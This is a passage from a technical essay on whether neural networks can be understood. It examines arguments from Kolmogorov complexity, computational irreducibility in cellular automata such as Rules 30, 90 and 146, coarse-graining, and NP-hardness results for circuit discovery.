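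They therefore propose that people aim to understand the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule, which fit into a few equations. They see little hope of communicating the rest, which came from the training data. This approach explains how a network came about but gives up on most other grades of understanding. It is still practical, because an engineer who understands those three parts can change them and build something new.

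Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, a popular reason to hope for a short explanation. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. That works, they say, because the atoms are interchangeable and retain traces of their past only briefly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

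### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the argument using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Rao treats an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f, and counts g as simple if K(g) is small.

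The Complexity Gap Theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g give different outputs on at least one input. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, because a function in this sense is just a pairing of inputs with outputs.
3. So the shortest program for g also computes f.
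4. K(f) is therefore no larger than K(g), which contradicts the supposition that g is simpler.

This result follows almost directly from the definition, since no exact description can be shorter than the shortest one. The proof uses no facts about neural networks and applies equally to a payroll program. It also doesn't show how long the shortest program for any real network is. The result rules out only shorter explanations that match the network on every input, so there could still be a far simpler one that is wrong on a single input out of a trillion.

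### A random table and a one-line rule

How much shorter an explanation can be if it tolerates a few errors depends on the function. A function that takes 20 binary inputs and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so a complete table of its answers takes 1,048,576 bits. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such tables, about 500 times the number of programs at least ten bits shorter than a table. Each program computes at most one table, so at most about one table in 500 has a program that short. If coin flips decide the answers, the function almost certainly has no exact description much shorter than its table.

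Parity is a function of the same 20 inputs. Its output is yes when the number of 1s is odd, which explains the function completely. Every input matters, because flipping any one of them reverses the output, and someone who knows just 19 of them has to guess. A network with a few million weights could compute parity or store the random table, and its file would be the same size either way. So a short explanation can exist even when the file is large and every part is involved.

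Rao also states a theorem about random functions, that with near certainty every explanation up to almost the full length of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store 60% of the table and answer "no" everywhere else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is about 189,000 bits here.

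For large random tables, information theory gives the exact trade-off between the length of a description and its accuracy. A description that gets a fraction δ of the entries wrong needs 1 − h(δ) bits per entry, where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). For the table above, an error rate of 25% takes about 198,000 bits, 10% takes 557,000 and 1% takes 964,000. Rao is therefore right about random functions, which have no short approximate descriptions.

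A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity. The answers in one part of a random table give no information about the answers in another, so a network that had learned only random answers would do no better than chance on new inputs. These theorems don't settle how much of what a network has learned is regular and how much is arbitrary detail, which is an empirical question.

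### Local explanations and regulation

Rao's other results imply less than their wording suggests. One concerns local explanations, which need to hold only near a particular input. If a model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, explaining it everywhere to within an error δ can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. According to Rao, explaining it within distance r of one input takes only on the order of log(Lr/δ) bits.

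The proof is complete only when r is at most δ/L. In a region that small, the output can hardly change, so a single number describes it. If a loan score moves by at most 0.01 for every €100 of income, then "0.71" is accurate to within 0.01 for anyone whose income is within €100 of the applicant's, all else being equal. But it doesn't explain why the applicant's score is 0.71. For larger regions, the proof leaves out the space needed to store the different values the output takes across the region.

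A further theorem states that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error together. It combines the Complexity Gap Theorem with a worst-case measure of error, under which one wrong prediction is enough to make the error non-negligible. The theorem guarantees an error only as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs, however complex the model is. It does not apply to a rule that accepts explanations with one wrong prediction in a million. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency", may contain a contradiction, but sufficient transparency need not mean an explanation without any errors. Rao's better advice is that regulators should state how much error they will accept, and for what purpose.

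Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem that does take the model's performance into account. It uses the model's surprisal at the right answer to a question, measured in bits, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. If we add this to the length of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to the question, the total is at least the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer, apart from small terms. A model that performs well usually has low surprisal, so if the answers are complex, the explanation has to be long.

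The bound is weaker than it sounds, because a program can just print the answer. The shortest program is therefore never much longer than the answer, so the theorem does not require an explanation of a 300-word reply to be much longer than 300 words. For an explanation of the whole model, the minimum length is about that of the longest explanation required for any single reply, which is still far below terabytes. Suzuki and Wang consider only completely faithful explanations, and they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use.

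### Short code that explains no moves

All these theorems use program length as a proxy for how hard something is to understand. Rao says outright that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. Networks trained by self-play are a counterexample to this claim.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained weights hold megabytes of information. A short program could contain the rules, the layout of the network, the training procedure and a random seed, the number from which a computer derives all its "random" choices. If the computation is exactly repeatable, this program recreates every weight and then plays every move as the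 trained network would. Because the program is short, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low, and in Rao's terms the program is a perfect explanation. But someone could study its code for a year without learning why the network gives up a knight in one position and keeps it in another.

Finzi and colleagues criticize Kolmogorov complexity for ignoring computing time. In Go, for example, a short program could try every continuation to the end of the game and choose a winning move whenever one exists. Perfect Go therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though the program would never finish in practice. Only players who cannot carry out that search need the long tail of rules that Lillicrap and Kording describe, but that includes every human and every computer.

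Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within a set time, they pick the one with the smallest total of program length and bits still needed to specify the data. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure the observer can find, and the remaining bits measure what looks random to the observer. Less computing time can mean a longer description. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule repeatedly updates a grid of cells. Someone without time to apply the rule thousands of times has to learn a catalogue of the shapes that appear, how they move, and what happens when they collide. That catalogue is longer than the rule but much more useful to someone with so little computing time.

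Program length also fails in the opposite direction. A telephone directory is almost impossible to compress, and nobody finds it mysterious.

Language models are harder to describe briefly than AlphaZero, which generates its own training data through self-play. Their training code is short, but a program that recreates the weights from scratch must also contain the training text, which for leading models is larger than the weights, so the program is not a short description. Much of that text records facts that can't be derived from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there are red ones in a famous song. People have similar knowledge about roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

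File size overstates how much a model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount more directly. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, a stronger "teacher" selects which ones the student trains on, and the researchers count the bits needed to record the selections. When the two models agree, recording a selection takes almost no bits. Anyone with the record can repeat the training and get the same student. For models that divided their training compute efficiently between model size and data, the record took about one bit per weight, compared with the 16 bits developers commonly use to store each one. Among models that predicted text equally well, the larger ones compressed to smaller sizes, so a model with more weights is not always more complex.

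This weakens the argument from size only slightly. At one bit per weight, a model with a trillion weights would still take up 125 gigabytes, and a list of selections is no easier to read than a list of weights.

### What an explanation may leave out

A good explanation of how a library works describes the catalogue and the shelving but not the contents of the books. An explanation of a language model could likewise describe how the model stores and retrieves facts about objects without listing the facts. Its length would also depend on what the reader already knows. "It associates balloons with what most adults do" is informative to an adult, but someone who had never heard of a balloon would need a longer explanation. Lillicrap and Kording could fairly object that nobody could rebuild the model from such an explanation. The explanation would therefore be incomplete, but people seldom need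 to rebuild a thing to understand how part of it works.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases limits how much an explanation can leave out. The account of Leela's look-ahead, for instance, missed the late layers' bias toward safe play. If an explanation covers 95% of inputs and identifies the other 5% as outside its scope, an inspector knows where to look. An explanation that is right 99% of the time but gives no sign of where it fails may be worse for safety. Kolmogorov complexity and average error don't measure whether an explanation identifies its own gaps.

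### Long explanations that people can search

Suzuki and Wang argue that an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, whatever it contains. They calculate that someone who read day and night for a year would take in about 4 billion bits, while a small model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even after heavy compression. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, which amounts to at most 233,000 bits. They also argue that any regularity in a long explanation would allow a shorter version.

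These figures assume that one person has to read the whole thing. Nobody has read all of medicine or all the laws of a large country, but doctors and lawyers find the parts they need. People may be able to use explanations of certain networks in the same way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines sparse models like the one with OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each have their own explanation. The same is not true of ordinary, dense models. A collection of these explanations would work like an encyclopaedia, and the project's website is named Weightpedia.

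Whether searching an encyclopaedia counts as understanding depends on how many entries each question needs. If a dozen entries explain why the model gave a certain answer, a person who reads them understands that answer, even if there are millions of others. But looking up single entries helps little when the answer depends on small contributions from a million of them. To show that a model never does something, someone would have to check every entry and how the entries combine. A machine could check them, but people would then be relying on its results.

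Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the sceptical position as the claim that, as systems become more complex, faithful explanations become complex so fast that they are useless. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. That is a good reason to expect progress, since researchers can run any experiment they like on a network, but it does not show that the explanations will be short. To test the sceptics' claim, researchers need to measure how fast explanations grow as systems become more complex.

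### Length against error

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, offers early evidence on this question. The researchers removed parts of a model to find the smallest circuit that still did a given task. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, so each task has a curve of circuit size against error. When sparse and dense models performed similarly overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, the opposite of what the sceptic in Potts's essay would expect.

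However, the tasks were simple, and a count of connections leaves out the words needed to explain what each connection does. Barez and colleagues report that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and that training them takes substantially more computation than usual.

A more decisive study would use a dense model that people rely on. Researchers would write explanations of increasing length and test how well each one predicts the model's behaviour on inputs not used to write it. The length would have to include everything a reader needs, such as the list of features, their definitions and the rules for combining them. Rare and dangerous inputs would need a separate score, because an average over ordinary inputs hides the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

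Researchers would then have to repeat the study on larger models. If the length needed for 1% error grew in proportion to the information in the model, even approximate explanations would soon be too long for a person to follow. If it grew much more slowly, size alone would not prevent that degree of understanding. The shape of each curve would also be informative. For a parity-like behaviour, the error would drop to almost nothing once the explanation included the right rule. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about heavy tails, the error would instead fall gradually as the explanation grew, and no short explanation would capture most of what the model does.

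## Can a network only be run, and not understood?

Even when a process has a short and complete description, running it may be the only way to find out what it will do. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. If a trained network's computation is irreducible, the argument goes, no explanation can let us predict what the network will do sooner than running it would, and looking for such an explanation is a waste of effort.

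### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either 1 or 0, with a rule for writing the next row. A cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value, 1 or 0, to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight new values as a binary number.

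Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the first five rows are

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of the third row, for example, is 0 because in the row above both the cell and its left neighbour were 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and passes the standard tests of randomness. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about this column, including whether finding its nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the prize problems, nobody can yet prove even that the column never repeats.

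Rule 90 looks just as simple but has a shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, which gives

```
        1
      1 0 1
    1 0 0 0 1
  1 0 1 0 1 0 1
1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

After four steps only the two end cells are 1, and the same is true after 8, 16 or any other power of two. So we can tell without computing the earlier rows that the row after 1,024 steps has a 1 at each end and 2,047 zeros between them.

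### What mathematicians have proved

Wolfram claims informally that most complex processes are like Rule 30 and have no shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to define what having no shortcut means. The definition can't just require a program to pass through every earlier row, because a program could compute each row with 0s and 1s swapped, then swap the final row back. That program would never write down the earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut.

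Their definition therefore allows stand-ins. A process is irreducible if every program that gives the nth state, for every n, must produce along the way a series of stand-ins for the earlier states, in order. A stand-in is anything from which a program can work out the true state in much less time than an average step takes. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program for such a process can be faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. The proof takes any program for the process and changes it to work out and write down the true state at each stand-in. This adds little time, and the changed program is a step-by-step simulation, so it cannot be faster than the best one. The original program takes about as long, so it cannot be much faster either.

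The words "for every n" are necessary because any single row has a trivial shortcut, a program that just prints it. Irreducibility can therefore only be a property of a process that goes on indefinitely.

The theorem describes what follows if a process is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process is irreducible, and listed Rule 30 among the candidates. Zwirn (2013) refined the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* and gave two more candidates, but wrote that "a rigorous proof remains to be found". Zwirn also reports work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that a game with a shortcut can appear to lose it when someone restates the rules in an equivalent form. So people may fail to find a shortcut partly because of how they have described the process.

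### Wolfram's argument about training

Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, applied the idea to networks by studying a much simpler system called a "rule array". This is a cellular automaton with a separate choice between two rules for each cell at each step. These choices serve as the weights. To train the array, Wolfram repeatedly changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, a pattern grown from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 30 steps. Training succeeded after 1,705 attempted changes, 780 of which were kept.

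Wolfram could find no mechanism in the successful arrays, only complicated behaviour that happened to last the right number of steps. A similar task, with a target of 50 steps, had a simple solution that used the second rule at just one well-chosen place, but random changes normally missed it. Wolfram also used standard engineering methods to build an array that computes one step of Rule 30. Its workings were easy to follow, but it was considerably larger than the arrays that training found.

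Wolfram concludes that training picks out pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, rather than building mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the best explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. If this is right, requiring a network to be understandable would restrict it to reducible computations, and it would lose most of its power.

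The experiments show that training can find solutions nobody would design, but they are weaker evidence that those solutions have no explanation. Wolfram judges mainly by how complicated the pictures look, and he expects, but has not proved, that the computations are irreducible. The weights of networks that multiply modulo a prime also seemed to lack a simple pattern until someone put the numbers in a better order. The survival task also starts from only one row, so a solution that works on that row by luck counts as a complete success. A network that must answer new questions is less likely to succeed by luck.

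Even in Wolfram's small models, whether the result is understandable also depends partly on the training method. Wolfram tried a method that tests every possible single change and makes the best one. Starting from a uniform array, it found a slow but "mechanical" solution to the survival task, though it got stuck when learning a function with sudden jumps. OpenAI's sparse models give another reason to doubt a fixed trade-off between power and clarity, since enlarging them while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

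*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues differently for a stronger conclusion, that the valuable capabilities of a language model are exactly the ones nobody can explain. Leela's look-ahead is hard to reconcile with a similar claim about chess networks, because it helps the network find winning moves and researchers have explained part of it. Wolfram expects no traditional mathematical science of machine learning, while *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* takes the opposite view. It describes a working assumption of mechanistic interpretability, that networks' circuits carry out algorithms people can understand to some degree.

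Wolfram concedes that machine learning typically fails when the task itself is irreducible, because the network would have to get every step right. He also concedes that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that follow simple laws of their own. A gas, for example, follows simple laws even though its molecules move chaotically. But he doubts whether the pockets in a neural network have anything to do with what people want to know about it.

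### Predicting an agent in the world

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, applies irreducibility to an advanced AI system together with its surroundings. It compares such a system to an animal in an ecosystem. Ecologists can't forecast in detail how an invasive species will spread, because the species, its neighbours and the habitat keep changing one another. The essay argues that an AI system acting in the world will be similar, so running it in a given environment is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour there, and studying its circuits would be no faster. Models that ignore most of the detail could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things. The essay's example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females but doesn't explain most other traits.

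In the comments, a reader named Erik agreed that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but pointed out that someone who roughly knows how it works can still predict that it will win. He imagined a chess program that was a single large network. If researchers found that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to clearly winning positions, they could guess that it would play well before it had played a game. Another reader, Beth, objected that the argument "proves much too much", because it would also apply to people, and we predict people fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge. In a third comment, a reader said that irreducibility makes a yes-or-no question out of how hard a system is to predict, which is a matter of degree.

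The essay's author accepted most of this, but still argued that working out a system's intentions from its internal data is difficult and that the results may not hold in unfamiliar surroundings. This argument is empirical and reasonable, but it no longer depends on irreducibility.

Erik's example works because so many different games end in a win for AlphaZero that the details hardly matter. The details do matter when the claim is that something never happens, such as a system deceiving its users. Another commenter defended the essay on similar grounds, arguing that an AI system might cause harm through long chains of events in the world that inspecting its internals wouldn't reveal. That limits what anyone can forecast about the world, but it doesn't show that they can't understand the network. Someone can know exactly how a thermostat works without knowing how often the heating will come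 on next winter.

### Knowing the mechanism without the outcome

Rule 30 shows that knowing a mechanism is different from predicting its outcome. Its mechanism fits into one sentence, and anyone can check it against any row. But nobody has a quick way to find the millionth row, and computing it row by row takes about a trillion cell updates. If Rule 30 is irreducible, no quick way exists, but the one-sentence mechanism is still correct and complete.

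Zwirn and Delahaye take a different view of understanding, in which to understand something is to be able to predict its final state or at least anticipate it intuitively. They suggest that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there might therefore be no way to understand consciousness. By that standard, nobody understands Rule 30. However, irreducibility rules out only one of the five grades of understanding, which is predicting outputs with less computation than running the system takes. People can still explain a behaviour by the parts that produce it, and they can do so after the event. Beckage and colleagues, the ecologists on whom the 2022 essay relies, say that researchers can often explain in hindsight how an ecosystem changed even if they could not have predicted it.

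A defender of Wolfram could answer that a list of a trillion updates is a poor explanation of why one cell is black. That is a fair objection, but it is about the explanation's length, so it depends on whether a shorter description exists at a higher level.

### Coarse-graining Rule 146

Physicists routinely simplify a detailed description by grouping details together and tracking only the groups, a method called coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether this could make complex cellular automata predictable. They tried to group cells into blocks, give each block a single value, and find a new rule for the blocks. The new rule had to match the original exactly, so that running the original and then grouping the cells gave the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule.

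Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Here are three steps of Rule 146 from a starting row with nine 1s, with the block values on the right where they apply:

```
start    000 111 111 111 000    →  0 1 1 1 0
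step 1   001 011 111 110 100
step 2   010 001 111 100 010
step 3   101 010 111 010 101    →  0 0 1 0 0
```

The cells develop a complicated pattern, but for every starting row the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Under Rule 146 a cell becomes 1 only if the three cells above it read 111, 100 or 001. If three neighbouring cells all become 1, the triples above them overlap, which limits what the middle triple can be. It can't be 001, because the next triple would begin with 01, and no triple that begins with 01 produces a 1. It can't be 100, because the previous triple would end with 10, and no triple that ends with 10 produces a 1. The middle triple must therefore be 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well, so all five cells above were 1. In the same way, five 1s in a row always come from seven, and seven from nine.

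Rule 128 is easy to predict. Whether a block will be all 1s after 3,000 steps can be predicted by checking whether 6,003 particular cells were all 1 at the start, while a simulation would need about nine million cell updates. But the blocks give no information about the intricate pattern around them, and from a random starting row, a block will almost never be all 1s after that many steps.

Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it only "potentially" so. The case for Rule 110 is stronger. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A large enough shortcut that worked for every starting row would speed up computations that mathematicians have proved cannot be sped up much, which is why Israeli and Goldenfeld count Rule 110 as irreducible.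 Zwirn and Delahaye, who consider only runs from a single 1, list it as a candidate.

Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse-graining, but a trivial one. The sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. Suppose we give each block of five cells the value 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Every block then has the value 0 from the first step onwards. This example refutes the claim that an irreducible system has no predictable features, but we learn little about Rule 110 from it.

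Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The new rule can be as complex as the old one, so having a coarse-graining does not make a rule predictable. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They did not know whether this was due to a lack of computing power or something deeper.

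### When a higher level predicts itself

If some coarse descriptions work and others fail, it would help to have a test that tells them apart. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, propose one. Call the detailed state of a system X and the coarse description Z. The coarse level is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

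where I(A; B) is the amount of information that A gives about B. In other words, someone who knows the history of the coarse level could not predict its future any better by also knowing every detail underneath. They compare such levels to software. What the command c = a + b does depends on the values of a and b, but not on the state of individual electrons in the computer.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to distribute them, but only 41 possible values for the number on the left. If 30 are on the left, that number falls by one with probability 0.75q and rises by one with probability 0.25q, whichever molecules they are, so predicting the number on the left requires only its current value, not the location of each molecule.

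Another example is the Hopfield network, a neural network that stores several patterns and tends to restore one when it starts from a damaged version of it. Rosas and colleagues describe the network's state by its similarity to each stored pattern. They show that the total input to every neuron depends only on these similarities, so the similarities determine the odds of every next state. In a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, the five similarities are therefore enough to predict their own changes.

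Some simulations forecast how many refugees will be in each of several camps by tracking every person. Where the numbers per camp form a closed level, a program can track only those numbers without losing accuracy. This can save a lot of computing time, because the running time then depends mainly on the number of places rather than the number of people.

A coarse description can be closed without being interesting. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells above it are 1. If the cells form a ring, the number of 1s always stays odd or always stays even, so this property predicts itself perfectly, but it is only a single bit of information. The Hopfield example is also easier than a trained network, because its designer calculated the weights from the stored patterns and so knew which coarse quantities to look at. With most trained networks, researchers have to find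 those quantities. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* suggests that finding the right level of coarse-graining may be a promising approach, but Rosas and colleagues warn that their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems.

### One pass or thousands

Irreducibility concerns processes that can run for any number of steps, but a single pass through a network takes a fixed number, set by how many layers it has (15 in Leela's case). Wolfram notes the same difference between his models. An ordinary cellular automaton applies the same rule over and over, while a rule array, like a network that passes data straight through, applies each choice of rule only once.

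Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, then, the question of whether one pass through Leela is irreducible doesn't arise. Running the network also takes little compute, so researchers who want its output on a particular position have little need for a shortcut. That doesn't make a single pass easy to understand, since it may involve millions of weights at once. Checking a property for every possible input is a separate problem, which proofs of computational hardness address. Neither difficulty comes from having to follow a long series of steps.

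To write a long answer, however, a language model runs many times. It produces a piece of a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text, so it may use the same weights thousands of times. Wolfram points out that a sufficiently simplified version of this procedure resembles a tag system, which repeatedly removes a block from the start of a sequence and adds another at the end. Tag systems, he notes, can behave in extremely complex ways. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly writes out successive rows of Rule 30. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can work out the model's last line without doing about as much work as writing out all the rows. Yet a person who knows that the model is following Rule 30 understands what it is doing very well, and can check every line.

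A coarse description also has to be more accurate to predict a long run. If it predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. Whether one error matters depends on the system. In the two-chamber gas, a small miscount soon fades because the numbers drift back towards an even split. In an agent that sends emails, spends money and reacts to the replies, a small difference early on could change everything that follows. The argument from irreducibility is therefore strongest against detailed forecasts of what an agent will do over a long period, and much weaker against explanations of how a network produces a single output.

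### Cheaper than running the network

Whether any of this applies to a real network depends on whether a coarse description of the network can predict its behaviour on new inputs with less computation than running it. This is possible for one trained network, which adds modulo 113. It performs many thousands of multiplications to reach an answer that anyone can predict with one addition and at most one subtraction.

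Nobody has yet shown anything comparable for a whole language model. A study that measures how an explanation's error falls as the explanation gets longer could also record how much computation each prediction takes. That total would have to include the computation used to read the features off the input, since a description that requires running most of the model first saves little computation. A smaller network trained to imitate the model would be a useful comparison. It might predict the answers with little computation without explaining anything, so a coarse description would have to do more, such as correctly predict the effect of an intervention.

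For long runs, researchers could borrow the test from Rosas and colleagues. They would record a coarse summary of an agent's state, such as its current goal and which parts of the task it has finished, and train one program to predict from this summary what the agent will be doing several hundred steps later. A second program would make the same prediction from both the summary and all of the agent's activations. If the second program did no better, that would be evidence that the summary captured everything relevant to its own future. If the second program did much better whatever summary the researchers chose, and its advantage grew with the size of the model, Wolfram's doubt about the pockets would look justified for agents of that kind.

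## Do proofs of computational hardness rule out understanding?

A network could have an explanation that is short enough to read but would take too long to find. Several computer scientists have precisely defined tasks such as "find the circuit for this behaviour" and proved that, if a standard conjecture is true, no efficient method can carry them out on every network. The proofs are sound and concern neural networks specifically, but they may not apply to the networks people actually train.

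### What hardness means

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A problem is in the class NP if there is an efficient way to check a proposed solution, even if finding one is difficult. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method. The hardness results below assume this conjecture, called P ≠ NP, or a closely related one. Exhaustive search would still solve the problems in these results eventually, but some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method.

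There are two common ways around NP-hardness. One is approximation, accepting an answer somewhat worse than the best. The other is to find a quantity k that stays small in practice, and a method whose running time may grow explosively with k but grows only as a fixed power of the input size n. A problem with such a method is called "fixed-parameter tractable". If k is 10 and n is a billion, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a trillion, which a computer can manage, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10⁹⁰, which is far too many.

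### A search on ten neurons

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied sufficient circuits, which are sets of neurons that give the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, both for a single input and for all inputs at once. One proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of finding a group of k people who all know one another.

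A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose that among four people, A knows B, A knows C, B knows C, and C knows D. We can build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. When the input is 1, every person neuron outputs 1. A pair neuron adds the outputs of its two person neurons and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both of them are. The output neuron gives 1 if at least three pair neurons are active. With all ten neurons, the network outputs 1.

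A sufficient circuit needs the input, the output, three pair neurons and a neuron for each person in those pairs. It is smallest when the three pairs involve only three people, who must then all know one another. Here A, B and C all know one another, so the smallest circuit has eight neurons.

The obvious way to look for the smallest circuit is to delete neurons one at a time and undo any deletion that changes the answer. If we first delete the pair C–D, then D is no longer needed either, and we reach the eight-neuron circuit. But if we first delete A–B, the three remaining pairs involve all four people, so we can't delete anything else and are left with nine neurons. This circuit isn't the smallest, even though every neuron in it is necessary to it.

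With four people, we can try all four groups of three. With 100 people and a target group of 20, the network has at most about 5,000 neurons, but there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ groups to try. Trying them all at a billion groups per second would take about 17,000 years. Better methods skip most of the groups, but if P ≠ NP, none of them is efficient on every network of this kind.

This network is still easy to understand, even with 5,000 neurons. We know what each neuron does and what the network will output for either input. We can't find its smallest sufficient circuit, but we don't need that to explain how the network works.

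### Hard and easy questions about circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the usual ways around NP-hardness mostly fail here. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest we choose, though these theorems do not exclude a method that always stays within some larger factor. In a second paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) found that the problem stays hard when the network has few layers, few inputs and small weights, and even when the circuit itself is small.

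Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for other questions that researchers ask. It is NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes an output, or a small set whose activations, transplanted from another run, reproduce that run's output. Questions about all inputs can be harder still, because we can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but to check it on every input we have to rule out a failure on any of them. They think this partly explains why a circuit can match a model on a test set and then fail on other data.

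Some useful questions are easy to answer. To find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, we only need to check each neuron's activations. It is also easy to find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be necessary to it. Suppose we delete the neurons one by one, in any order. The behaviour is present at the start and gone at the end, so at some point a single deletion destroys it. The neurons left just before that deletion form the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 30 tests, even in a network of a billion neurons. The drawback is that the circuit may contain many other neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

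Adolfi and colleagues suspect that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time, does well mainly because it solves this easier problem. That would explain its mixed record, since a solution to the easier problem may be large or fail on new inputs.

A third question is whether a behaviour survives the deletion of any combination of neurons from a chosen set. Checking this for a set of 20 neurons on a single input takes about a million tests, however large the rest of the network is.

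### Transparent models can be hard too

Earlier work asked about inputs rather than circuits. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three classes of model that answer yes or no. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, ask about one input at a time and branch on the answer. Linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The third class was ordinary neural networks with several layers. For a model that decides on loans, the questions would be these:

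| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision, whatever the rest? | NP-hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

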